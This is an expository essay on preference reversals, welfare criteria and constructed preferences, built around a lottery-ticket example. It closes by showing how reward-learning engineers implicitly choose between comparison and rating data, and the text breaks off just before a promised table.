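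| Part of the experience | P-bet | Dollar bet |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of waiting | 60 | 30 |
| After a win | 30 | 120 |
| After a loss | −100 | −10 |
| Average after the draw | 17 | 29 |
| Average including the wait | 77 | 59 |

The dollar bet is better on average if he counts only what happens after the draw, but the P-bet is better if he includes the wait. If he could judge with hindsight, the answer would depend on luck. The P-bet would turn out better only if it won and the dollar bet lost. That happens 63% of the time if the draws are independent, so the P-bet would usually give her the better experience after the draw, even though its average is lower.

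He has to decide before the draw, so he needs a rule for combining the possible results. The three conditions apply to feelings that follow one another in time, not to chance outcomes. He could average the results by probability, but Ruth might prefer to avoid a small risk of a very bad experience, just as she might with money. He also needs to predict her feelings, and people are poor at predicting even their own.

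### Would people choose what makes them happier?

Ruth's brother could ask which ticket would make her happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested how often such answers match people's choices. They gave hypothetical decisions to 633 Cornell students, 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, and a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that allowed six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would give them more happiness or life satisfaction.

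The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but the disagreements were systematic. The table shows some of the students' decisions, excluding answers that predicted no difference in happiness.

| Decision | Happier with the first, chose the second | Happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
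| A sociable college or a selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

In all seven decisions that set money against something else, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. Noise is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. In the career decision, 62% of students expected to be happier following their passion, but only 30% chose to, so the majority choice was the opposite of the majority prediction.

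Some of the disagreement may come from asking the same person both questions. The average gap between the shares was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when different people answered each one. The wording also mattered. In the Denver sample, choices conflicted with predicted life satisfaction 11% of the time and with each of two measures of happiness 17% of the time.

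Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 41%. Happiness was by far the best single predictor, followed by a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. In the career decision, adding the other aspects raised the share of variation explained by 13 percentage points.

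Someone who equates welfare with happiness has to conclude that over a third of the students chose the wrong career. Yet only 7% of the students said that any conflict between their choices and their expected happiness was a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret one. Many explained that they were giving up some happiness for their family or for long-term goals. Both the choices and the happiness were imaginary, so the study can't show how these students would actually have felt, but it is good evidence that people knowingly aim at things other than their own happiness.

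### What a report of happiness measures

Bernheim doubts that a welfare standard can be based on reports of happiness, partly because people decide for themselves what the words in those reports mean. For example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier drinking wine, but she takes a soda because she has to drive home. Her idea of "happier" includes the evening's pleasure but not her safety.

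A broader question about life satisfaction might bring in everything she cares about, but it wouldn't settle how much each thing should count. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, imagine a man whose only relevant sensations are hunger, at 3, and fatigue, at 6, where higher numbers are better. If he reports his happiness as 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue. If he reports his satisfaction as 5, he has done the reverse. The difference comes from what he associates with the words "happiness" and "satisfaction", which is a poor reason to prefer one set of weights.

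Time raises a similar problem. Researchers can message people throughout the day to ask how they feel, but someone still has to combine the answers. Kahneman and colleagues have a rule for this, so the objection has less force against them, though a person who cares more about the near future may not accept the rule. Asking people to take their prospects into account doesn't help much, because hope and anxiety are already part of how they feel now, and Bernheim can't see how to word a question that separates these feelings from an overall judgment of the future.

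Bernheim's most damaging objection concerns the scale. In his 2008 paper, he supposes that people use the midpoint *m* for their typical level of well-being. If *u* is someone's well-being now and *ū* is the level they expect on average, they report

*m* + *u* − *ū*.

On a scale from 1 to 7, their reports will then average 4 no matter how good their lives become. This could explain why average reported happiness hasn't risen with incomes in some countries, even if people are much better off. It could also explain some apparent cases of adaptation. For example, people who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as other people, yet many would pay a large sum to reverse it.

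Kahneman and colleagues defend self-reports by arguing that the neutral point, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", stays fixed even when the things that produce it change, as "neither hot nor cold" does. An observer estimated the discomfort of 53 of the colonoscopy patients each minute, and the average of the observer's peak and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. This suggests that people use similar scales, at least for pain during a short procedure. Other defenders point out that reports of happiness correlate with brain activity and other physical measures. Bernheim replies that such correlations show only that the measures have something in common, which might not be well-being.

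He does accept self-reports as evidence of what people would choose if they understood their options. That use seems reasonable, and shifting scales are less of a problem for Ruth than for comparisons between decades, because she would rate both tickets on the same afternoon. But rating is itself a valuation task, so her brother would again be relying on a number, and giving a number may change how she weighs the prize and the odds.

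### Using choices to weigh sensations

Choices can also mislead about what is better for a person, because choosing can itself feel good or bad. Ruth might pick the P-bet because she would blame herself if she chose the long-shot dollar bet and lost. If her brother chose the dollar bet for her, she would have no decision to regret, so she might be better off with it. She can't reveal this by choosing to let him decide, since she might then blame herself for that choice.

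Bernheim and colleagues try to solve this by combining people's choices with their reports of specific sensations. They ask people what each option would make them feel, then use the choices to estimate how much each sensation matters to them. With these weights, they can evaluate an outcome that somebody else picks, as long as people report how it makes them feel.

They tested the method online with 2,740 people who divided money with a partner. In one task, participants could take $2 and give their partner 50 cents, or take $4 and give nothing. Across seven such tasks, the share who picked the more equal option ranged from 32% to 83%. Participants also saw divisions that a computer had picked. They rated each division for guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction.

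Overall satisfaction had the largest effect on choices. Moving its rating from the bottom of the scale to the top raised the probability of choosing an option by 39 percentage points. The same change raised it by 31 points for happiness and 28 for financial satisfaction, but lowered it by 13 for guilt and 10 for unfairness. Guilt had an effect even though the model included happiness and satisfaction, which suggests that those two didn't capture everything people wanted. Correcting for errors in the ratings hardly changed the results. The weights people gave these factors also seemed stable, since weights from related tasks, in which people could avoid the decision altogether, predicted these choices well.

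By this measure, people were better off with a given division when the computer picked it than when they picked it themselves, especially if the division was unequal. Judging by their choices therefore overstates how much they gained from the more equal division. In some cases, people who chose to share would have been better off if someone else had imposed the selfish outcome.

The method would help Ruth's brother if her choice reflects a fear of blame, but it might not resolve her reversal. He would have to estimate the weights from her decisions, and he might get different weights from her prices than from her choices. He would also have to ask how she feels after a win and after a loss, then combine her answers.

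The method also assumes that people ultimately want only certain states of mind. In earlier work, Bernheim himself gave a reason to doubt this. He imagined a pill that produces all the sensations of a two-week holiday, along with the belief that it happened. He suspected that many people would still choose the real holiday, and he saw no good reason to overrule them.

### What Ruth would want if she knew everything

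Informed-preference theories can count such wishes, because they don't require people to care only about how they feel. The economist John Harsanyi drew the central distinction, between manifest and true preferences, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for rational choice. Harsanyi based welfare on true preferences, but he excluded antisocial ones, such as those arising from sadism or envy, when adding up a society's welfare.

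In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. For example, a fear of all dogs that began with one childhood bite might fade, while a dislike of barking might not.

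But being fully informed can itself change what a person wants for themselves. A fully informed person would have no use for a guidebook, for instance, though the actual person might need one. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, Ruth's good consists of what a fully informed and rational version of her would want the actual Ruth to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. His informed self would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

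In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel questioned whether one adviser could know enough. To compare very different lives, the adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. But part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is having no experience of the alternatives, so an adviser who had lived many other lives couldn't experience that one as its members do. An adviser who forgot each life before starting the next could avoid this problem, but would eventually have to remember them all at once, with no assurance that the resulting judgment would be sound.

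This is a serious objection to using the theory to compare whole lives. It matters much less for Ruth's tickets, since one person can easily know what it is like to win $10, to win $30 and to win nothing.

### Whether information would remove the reversal

Whether an informed adviser would still give Ruth's conflicting answers depends on what caused them. If she named $11 because she misunderstood the selling procedure, learning how it works would correct the mistake. If she named a rough figure because she couldn't work out what the dollar bet was worth, reasoning perfectly, as Harsanyi requires, should remove the reversal, provided she has a stable ranking to find.

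Information is less likely to help Ruth if the form of the question changes how much she cares about the prize and the odds, because she already knows both. Bernheim accepts that even well-informed judgments can depend on context. An adviser with the same psychology as Ruth might therefore pick the P-bet for her, but name a higher sum for the dollar bet when asked what each is worth to her.

The adviser would also know about this tendency and might try to correct for it, but knowing that the weights shift isn't enough to know which weights are right. The two men in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study who refused to change their answers were in a similar position.

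A theorist could require an ideal adviser to be consistent, but the adviser could meet that requirement by ranking either the P-bet or the dollar bet first. Railton's wording might seem to favour choices, since it refers to what the adviser would want for Ruth, not to a price. But if the theorist picks the P-bet because of that wording, the result depends on favouring choices over prices, not on the adviser's extra information.

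## The argument that there is no true preference to find

Even an ideal adviser can't report Ruth's true preference if she doesn't have one. Many psychologists think that people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks, and that how they do it depends on the question. If this is true of Ruth, her brother has been looking for something that doesn't exist, and he needs a way to decide without it.

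### Constructed and discovered preferences

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) borrows a joke about three baseball umpires from Tversky and Thaler. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, like a person whose preference is as definite as a body temperature but who may report it inaccurately. Another says he calls them as they are, like a person who knows their preferences as surely as the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best.

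This view makes a stronger claim than that people's answers are noisy or biased. An analyst who believes in a latent preference can write Ruth's price for the dollar bet as *v* + *b* + *e*, where *v* is what the ticket is worth to her, *b* is the bias that pricing introduces, and *e* is random error. If Ruth constructs her price, her answers may still vary around a typical figure, so *e* still has a meaning, but there is no *v* and therefore no bias away from it. The analyst can still split her $11 into $7.50 and $3.50, but only as arithmetic, because the $7.50 would not be what the ticket is worth to her.

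Slovic lists some ways people construct an answer. They may start from a prominent number and adjust it, rely on the most important attribute, ignore features the options share, or bring in a new consideration that favours one option. Different questions encourage different methods. In an experiment he published in 1975, people adjusted pairs of options until they found them equally good. When they later had to choose between the options in a pair, they tended to take the one better on the more important attribute, although they should have been indifferent if they were relying on a stored preference.

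The gap between choices and valuations can be very large. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A defender of latent preferences can still say that one or both tasks distort the answer, but the distortion would have to be very large to explain this difference.

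Slovic's claim mainly concerns complex or unfamiliar options, which would include many of the AI outputs that annotators judge. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives the example of Maryanne, a longtime vegetarian. She is unlikely to order a steak on a whim, but she may form her ranking of unfamiliar vegetarian dishes as she reads the menu.

The main rival view is the discovered preference hypothesis, which Charles Plott proposed in 1996, long after he and Grether had failed to make preference reversals disappear. He held that people have stable preferences but may need experience before their choices reflect them. On this view, Ruth's first answers to strange questions about lottery tickets would be poor evidence of what she wants, much worse than her answers after long practice.

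Both views allow Ruth's answers to settle down, but they differ on where. Suppose she could practise selling dollar bets in a market where they usually fetch $6, or in one where they usually fetch $12. If she is discovering a preference, she should end up with the same minimum price in both, but if she is constructing one, her price may settle near the going rate. After she has practised, a researcher could also ask her to choose between bets instead of pricing them. A ranking she has discovered should carry over to these choices, while one she has built only for pricing may not. The market evidence gives each view some support, because what people learned from money pumps carried over to new bets, but an arbitrary auction rule affected what people thought mugs were worth.

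Even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that Ruth has a stored ranking. As Bernheim points out, people may answer consistently because they weigh things up in a similar way each time.

### The rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, develop these doubts into a critique of much of behavioural welfare economics. Their target is preference purification, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have preferred without them. Their leading example is the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend "nudges", changes to how options are presented that steer people towards better choices without removing any. Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The argument has six steps:

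1. People's choices depend on things that seem irrelevant to their interests. In a 1990 experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12.
2. Purifiers judge welfare by what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
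3. This standard has to express the person's own judgment. An official who already had an objective measure of well-being could use it directly and wouldn't need to reconstruct anyone's preferences.
4. The standard also has to give the same ranking in every context. Otherwise it would vary just as the choices do, and the official couldn't use it to correct them.
5. Purifiers must therefore assume that each person has a capacity for error-free reasoning that produces a consistent, context-free ranking. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the inner rational agent, and they picture the rest of a person's psychology as a faulty shell around it.
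6. Neither psychology nor the theory of rational choice gives us reason to believe that people have this capacity.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification makes sense only if people behave as though they had another person inside them. They don't claim that anyone believes this inner person literally exists.

The last step needs the most defence. On the psychological side, Infante and colleagues consider Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. The display draws his attention to one option, and this explains both choices equally well. Calling one choice correct adds nothing to the explanation. Something similar may be true of Ruth. In a 1989 study that Slovic reviews, Schkade and Johnson recorded how long people looked at each feature of a bet. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time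 on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while people who didn't reverse showed little difference.

A purifier might identify the inner agent with the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 2. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and mainly helps when fast thinking runs into difficulty. We have no reason to assume that System 2 can produce a complete ranking by itself. Daniel Kahneman had earlier raised a related objection to Plott's hypothesis, arguing that rational choices need a psychological explanation just as much as irrational ones do.

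Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake. Suppose these facts don't determine which dessert is better for him overall. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whichever one is at the front, and he could take it without breaking any principle of sound reasoning. In that case, Joe's changing choices aren't evidence that he reasons badly.

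They find a real case of this kind in the work of Leonard Savage, who helped found modern expected utility theory. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage preferred Gambles 1 and 4, a combination that violates his own axioms. To find out what had gone wrong, he rewrote the gambles as prizes for a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

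| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100 because they pay the same whichever gamble he picks from a pair. Both choices then came down to whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they deny that he had to resolve the conflict this way. He decided to trust his answer to this third question more than his original choices. Someone who felt surer about Gamble 4 could have accepted the same axioms and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

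### Looking for Ruth's mistake

SuperReasoner's powers might not remove Ruth's conflict. She already knows the odds and the prizes, so if she merely weights them differently in the two tasks, her answers involve no false belief, faulty inference or lapse of self-control.

The powers would correct a misunderstanding of the sale. They would also help if she had named $11 because she couldn't work out what the dollar bet was worth to her, but only if the bet already had a definite worth to her. Whether it did is the point in dispute.

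In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden apply their critique to preference reversals. They argue that neither asking people for a choice nor asking them for a price is obviously biased, and that the two methods seem to call on different mental operations. They ask how anyone could determine which operation, if either, reveals the true preference.

Ruth's case is harder for them than Joe's in one respect, because her choice and her two prices form a cycle. A perfect reasoner would notice the cycle and might want to remove it, but could do so by changing any one of the three answers. If Ruth picks one arbitrarily, she will be consistent from then on, but her brother will have learned nothing about what she preferred before. The threat of a money pump doesn't show that she must have a ranking either. Infante and colleagues point out that nobody can exploit a person who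 refuses every trade, although no ranking of the options would explain that behaviour.

Some supposed mistakes fall outside the critique. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this can reasonably be called a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs objectively. No comparable standard ranks a 90% chance of $10 against a 30% chance of $30.

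### Replies to the critique

Infante and colleagues had also criticised the philosopher Hausman, who had defended purification. He replied in 2016 that we can sometimes tell what a person really wants without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he evidently prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues answered that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity. In front of the mirror he regrets buying the cake, but in the cafeteria he would regret not having brought enough money for it. An economist who takes his regret at the mirror to show his true preference has to assume that he weighs health, pleasure and spontaneity correctly there and incorrectly in the cafeteria.

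In his 2022 paper, Hausman concedes that Thaler and Sunstein's standard requires an inner rational agent. He proposes that officials rely on prudential rules of thumb instead. For example, fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse, better health is good for most people, and mousse has no other generally important advantage. He thinks this justifies displaying the fruit more prominently, since anyone who wants the mousse can still take it. He admits that such rules leave open what well-being consists of and are a questionable basis for coercion.

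This is a sensible standard for cafeterias and pension defaults, but it gives Ruth's brother little help. There is no well-supported generalisation about which of two tickets with the same average payout is better for people. He also isn't nudging her, because she can't take the other ticket if she dislikes the one he brings.

Bernheim agrees with the critics that true preferences are fictions, though possibly useful ones in models of behaviour. But he doesn't think deference depends on a stored preference. A well-informed judgment can deserve respect even if the person formed it on the spot, so both of Ruth's answers can still count.

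Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) replies to Sugden that Bernheim's approach does not rely on an inner agent, because it corrects only errors of fact or logic. Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021) accepts this for the part of the framework that leaves conflicts unresolved, but objects to the earlier step, in which the analyst excludes some answers as mistaken. For example, when people misunderstood compound interest, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi treated the value those people put on a plainly stated future payment as correct. Sugden compares the final payment and the rate of return, which describe the same investment, to two languages, neither more correct than the other. A person without financial training may respond to the rate of return without forming any belief about the final payment.

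The objection is a strong reason not to infer a mistake from a failed test alone, but some answers can still be shown to be mistaken. Suppose Omar forgets to compound and expects $19 from the investment that will pay him $23.97. He is wrong about what he will receive, and an analyst can correct him without any theory of his inner self. If he has no figure in mind, Sugden's doubt remains. An analyst should therefore ask people what they expect to receive as well as test their knowledge of compound interest.

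Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees that the idea of latent preferences is problematic and presents a dilemma. If they are actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgment, which is implausible. If they are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may not reflect what people care about now. But she thinks Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is still defensible if we don't interpret it as a record of latent preferences.

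On her reading, a person's welfare depends on more basic desires about the features of the options, such as Ruth's desires for a good chance of winning and for a large prize. These desires may be too vague to settle how much each counts against the other. Each of Ruth's well-informed answers then reflects one permissible way to weigh them. If she never chooses one option when a second is available, the second appears to serve her desires better however she weighs them. If her answers conflict, there may be no fact about which ticket serves her desires better. The criterion can therefore leave the tickets unranked without implying that any of her answers was irrational.

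Sugden replies that the basic desires may also depend on context. The offer of a large prize might make Ruth care more about large prizes, rather than just make her notice this one. He cites Kahneman's maxim that nothing in life is as important as we think it is while we are thinking about it. This weakens the inference from agreement, because a new question might bring out different desires and reverse a comparison that has been stable so far. That is a reason to test agreement across more varied questions, but it doesn't show that Thoma's reading brings back the inner agent.

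### Valuing the opportunity to choose

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, identify two principles that conflict when choices depend on context. One is that a person's choice in each context shows what is better for them in that context. The other is that what is better for them doesn't depend on the context. If Ruth's prices count as choices between the tickets, someone who keeps the first principle could say that the P-bet is better for her while she is choosing and the dollar bet is better while she is pricing. That doesn't help her brother decide which ticket to bring her, because she will be neither choosing nor pricing when he brings it.

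Sugden's own proposal, as Thoma summarises it, is an opportunity criterion that ranks sets of options rather than individual options. A person gains whenever their set expands, so it is better for Ruth to choose between both tickets than to be offered only one, whichever she would pick. The analyst doesn't have to judge what she prefers or assume that her preferences are consistent.

Sugden's reasons for valuing opportunity depend on whom he is advising. He addresses citizens thinking about what they want from markets and governments, not an official judging their welfare from outside. He compares them to a 30-year-old choosing a pension. At 70 or 80, she might want to take a world cruise, pay for her own care, help her children buy homes or leave money to stray dogs. She can see that a larger pension is in her interest without knowing which of these she will want. Infante and colleagues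 add that people who know that context affects their choices may still want public decision-makers to respect those choices.

Sunstein objects that what matters most is welfare, meaning the kinds of lives people are able to have. Sugden replies that this is a question for an outside moral judge, and that he isn't writing for one. But a citizen may also care about how well she will use her opportunities. The opportunity criterion counts a shop's expansion from two jams to thirty as an improvement, yet Bernheim and Rangel's shopper buys nothing when there are thirty and might reasonably ask the shop to stock fewer.

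Ruth's brother can sometimes act on the criterion. If the lottery office lets people exchange tickets, he can bring either one and let her swap it. If it doesn't, he has to give her only the P-bet or only the dollar bet. Neither set of options contains the other, so the criterion can't rank them. A doctor who has to pick a treatment for an unconscious patient faces the same difficulty.

Infante and colleagues suggest that a professional in this position use what they call regularisation. The doctor adopts a model of good decisions and adjusts the patient's earlier answers to fit it, without claiming that the result was hidden in the patient's mind. Infante and colleagues compare this to an economist who maps unemployment and has to assign a person with two homes to one of them. Ruth's brother could use the correction for probability weighting this way, and would then bring the dollar bet.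 He would have to take responsibility for the model, since another reasonable one might favour the P-bet.

### Helping someone form a preference

If he can talk to Ruth before he goes, he could instead help her form a preference. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed this approach in 1993 for valuing environmental improvements. Economists often do this by asking people in a survey what they would pay for, say, cleaner air, but few people have a ready answer. In a 1993 experiment by Irwin and colleagues, 41% of participants chose better air quality over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade.

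Gregory and colleagues thought that survey designers should accept that they help to create such values and should work "as architects", not as archaeologists uncovering something already there. They recommended multi-attribute utility theory, a method that breaks a decision into smaller judgments. In a simple version, the analyst takes a person through these steps:

1. List what matters to them about the decision.
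2. Describe how each option performs on each of these points.
3. Give each option a score on each point, with 0 for the worst option and 100 for the best.
4. Decide how much weight each point should have, given the differences between the options.
5. Multiply the scores by the weights, add up the results, and reconsider any judgment that now seems wrong.

In 1999, John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for constructed preferences. They proposed checking the way a preference was constructed for known faults, such as considering too few objectives or avoiding difficult trade-offs.

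Valuing the air and the computer step by step could bring out considerations that people miss when they name a quick price, such as their neighbours' health. There are fewer such considerations to bring out with Ruth's tickets. The P-bet scores 100 on the odds and 0 on the prize, and the dollar bet scores the reverse. If *w* is the weight on the odds and 1 − *w* the weight on the prize, the P-bet's total is 100*w* and the dollar bet's is 100(1 − *w*). Which bet scores higher therefore depends only on whether *w* is above one half.

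Her brother therefore has to ask about the weight, and her answer may again depend on how he asks. He could give her a choice task, asking whether going from a 30% to a 90% chance matters more to her than going from a $10 to a $30 prize. She might say the odds matter more. Or he could give her a valuation task, asking how large a prize would make a 30% chance as good as the P-bet. If she says $25, the dollar bet comes out ahead, because its prize is $30. The steps make the conflict easier to see, but her brother's choice of question could still decide the result.

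Slovic discusses a similar worry that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about informed consent in medicine. If explaining the treatments helps to form the patient's preference, a doctor who explains them and then asks what the patient wants has more influence over the decision than it may seem. MacLean thought doctors should exercise that influence consciously and without dominating the patient, through a longer and more interactive conversation than usual, but he offered no simple rules for doing so.

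Slovic holds that a good process should be transparent, logical and not arbitrary, but he accepts that people who think carefully can reach different, equally legitimate justifications. Ruth's brother could therefore ask about the weights both ways and show her both results. If they favour different tickets, she should know that before she chooses.

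## Choosing the target of reward learning

Ruth's brother can show her both results and let her decide. Engineers who train an AI system can't do this for every judgment, because the system will face situations that nobody asked about. They need a target, which is a fixed standard for which outputs are better. In reward learning, the target is usually a function that engineers fit to people's answers. If people choose one output in comparisons but rate another higher, the engineers have to decide which answers the function should fit, and they can easily do so without noticing.

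### From answers to a reward

To infer a reward function *r*, which scores each output, engineers need a response model that gives the probability of each possible answer for any given *r*. They then look for the *r* that makes the answers they collected most probable.

For comparisons, the usual response model is the Bradley-Terry model. If someone compares outputs A and B, the probability that they pick A is

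exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))] = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

If the rewards are equal, people pick A half the time. A reward lead of 1 for A raises this to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Engineers can also estimate this lead from people's choices. If people pick A in a share *s* of comparisons, the best-fitting lead is ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)].

The simplest response model for ratings is a regression in which each rating of an output *x* equals *r*(*x*) plus a random error that averages zero. If people rate both A and B, the average of A's rating minus B's is the best estimate of *r*(A) − *r*(B).

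Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the AI system on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes it as a reformulation of the same objective, so engineers who use it still have to decide what the answers mean.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the comparison model to many other kinds of feedback. The analyst first specifies *C*, the set of options the person could have picked. The analyst then specifies a grounding function *ψ*, which translates each option into something the AI system could do. In the simplest version, the probability that the person picks option *c* is

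exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*))) / Σ exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*′))), where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*.

The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When *β* is zero they pick at random, and as it grows they come closer to always picking the best. With two options and *β* equal to 1, this choice model is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose someone switches off a robot in the middle of a task. Pressing the off button corresponds to a path on which the robot stops where it is, and doing nothing corresponds to the path the robot had planned. The analyst can therefore treat the press as a choice of the first path over the second. Similarly, the analyst can treat a demonstration as a choice from all the paths the person could have shown.

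In this formalism, *C*, *ψ* and perhaps *β* vary between feedback protocols, but *r* stays the same. It therefore assumes procedure invariance, with noise added. If a person compares two outputs and also rates them, a single *r* implies that the output they usually pick is also the one they usually rate higher. Noise can explain an occasional reversal, but not why someone would reliably choose the P-bet and price the dollar bet higher.

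To use the formalism, the analyst must also decide which options the person was choosing between when they answered, as Ruth's brother had to do when he coded her prices. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody shows the person an explicit set of options, the analyst may assume the wrong set and infer the wrong reward.

### Pooling comparisons with ratings

Suppose engineers collect 100 comparisons between two answers, A and B, and 70 favour A. The comparisons alone give A a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The engineers also collect 100 pairs of ratings, which alone give B an average lead of 0.7 points.

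To fit both kinds of answer to a single lead *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B), the engineers assume that one rating point equals one unit of reward. They also assume that the rating differences follow a normal distribution with variance *v*. Leaving out terms that don't depend on *d*, the best-fitting lead maximises

70 ln σ(*d*) + 30 ln σ(−*d*) − 100(*d* + 0.7)²/(2*v*).

At the maximum, the slope is zero, which gives

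0.7 − σ(*d*) = (*d* + 0.7)/*v*.

The left side is the gap between A's observed and predicted share of the comparisons. The right side is the gap between the predicted and observed rating difference, divided by the variance. A larger variance therefore gives the ratings less influence.

| Data | Assumed variance of rating differences | Fitted lead of A over B | Predicted share of comparisons that favour A |
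|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | Not needed | 0.85 | 70% |
| Both | 8 | 0.30 | 57% |
| Both | 3.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Both | 2 | −0.20 | 45% |
| Ratings only | Any | −0.70 | 33% |

The answers are the same in every row that uses both comparisons and ratings, but A wins if the variance is above 3.5 and B wins if it is below. An engineer who sets the variance for convenience therefore also decides whether comparisons or ratings should prevail. The number of answers also affects which option wins. With a variance of 8, collecting 400 pairs of ratings instead of 100 changes the lead as much as cutting the variance to 2, so B wins.

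The engineers could estimate the variance from the spread of the ratings, which is better than guessing, but the spread measures only how closely the ratings agree with one another. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants stated highly consistent values that still contradicted their choices. A pooled model would weight such values heavily because they were precise, whether or not they were a good guide to what people wanted.

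A routine check of the fit would at least reveal the problem. With a variance of 2, the model predicts that A will win 45% of the comparisons, about five standard errors below the observed 70%. The average rating difference is also 3.5 standard errors from its predicted value. Engineers who look only at the final ranking won't discover that a single reward doesn't describe these data.

Pooling answers from different people raises a similar problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors "optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". When engineers pool comparisons and ratings, the assumed variance and the number of answers determine how much each type counts, as Naik and Reck's weights on frames do, but nobody has chosen them for that purpose.

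### Any reward can fit any behaviour

The engineers could allow for bias and try to estimate it along with the reward. Suppose comparisons add a bias *b*c to A's true lead *d*, and ratings add a bias *b*v. The data then give

*d* + *b*c = 0.85 and *d* + *b*v = −0.70.

These are two equations with three unknowns. If the comparisons are unbiased, A leads by 0.85. If the ratings are unbiased, B leads by 0.70. If the biases are equal and opposite, A leads by 0.075. As with the gap between Ruth's price and her choices, more comparisons and ratings wouldn't settle which assumption is right.

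Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which contains all of the person's reasoning and biases and turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy π = *p*(*R*), which specifies what the person does in every situation. Even an observer who knows the whole policy can't recover *R*. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, for example one that outputs that policy whatever reward function it is given.

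Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also generate it, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
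2. A short addition to a program for the policy is enough to produce some absurd explanations, so these are among the simplest that fit.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little complexity. So simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward from its exact opposite.

The table applies their constructions to Ruth's answers.

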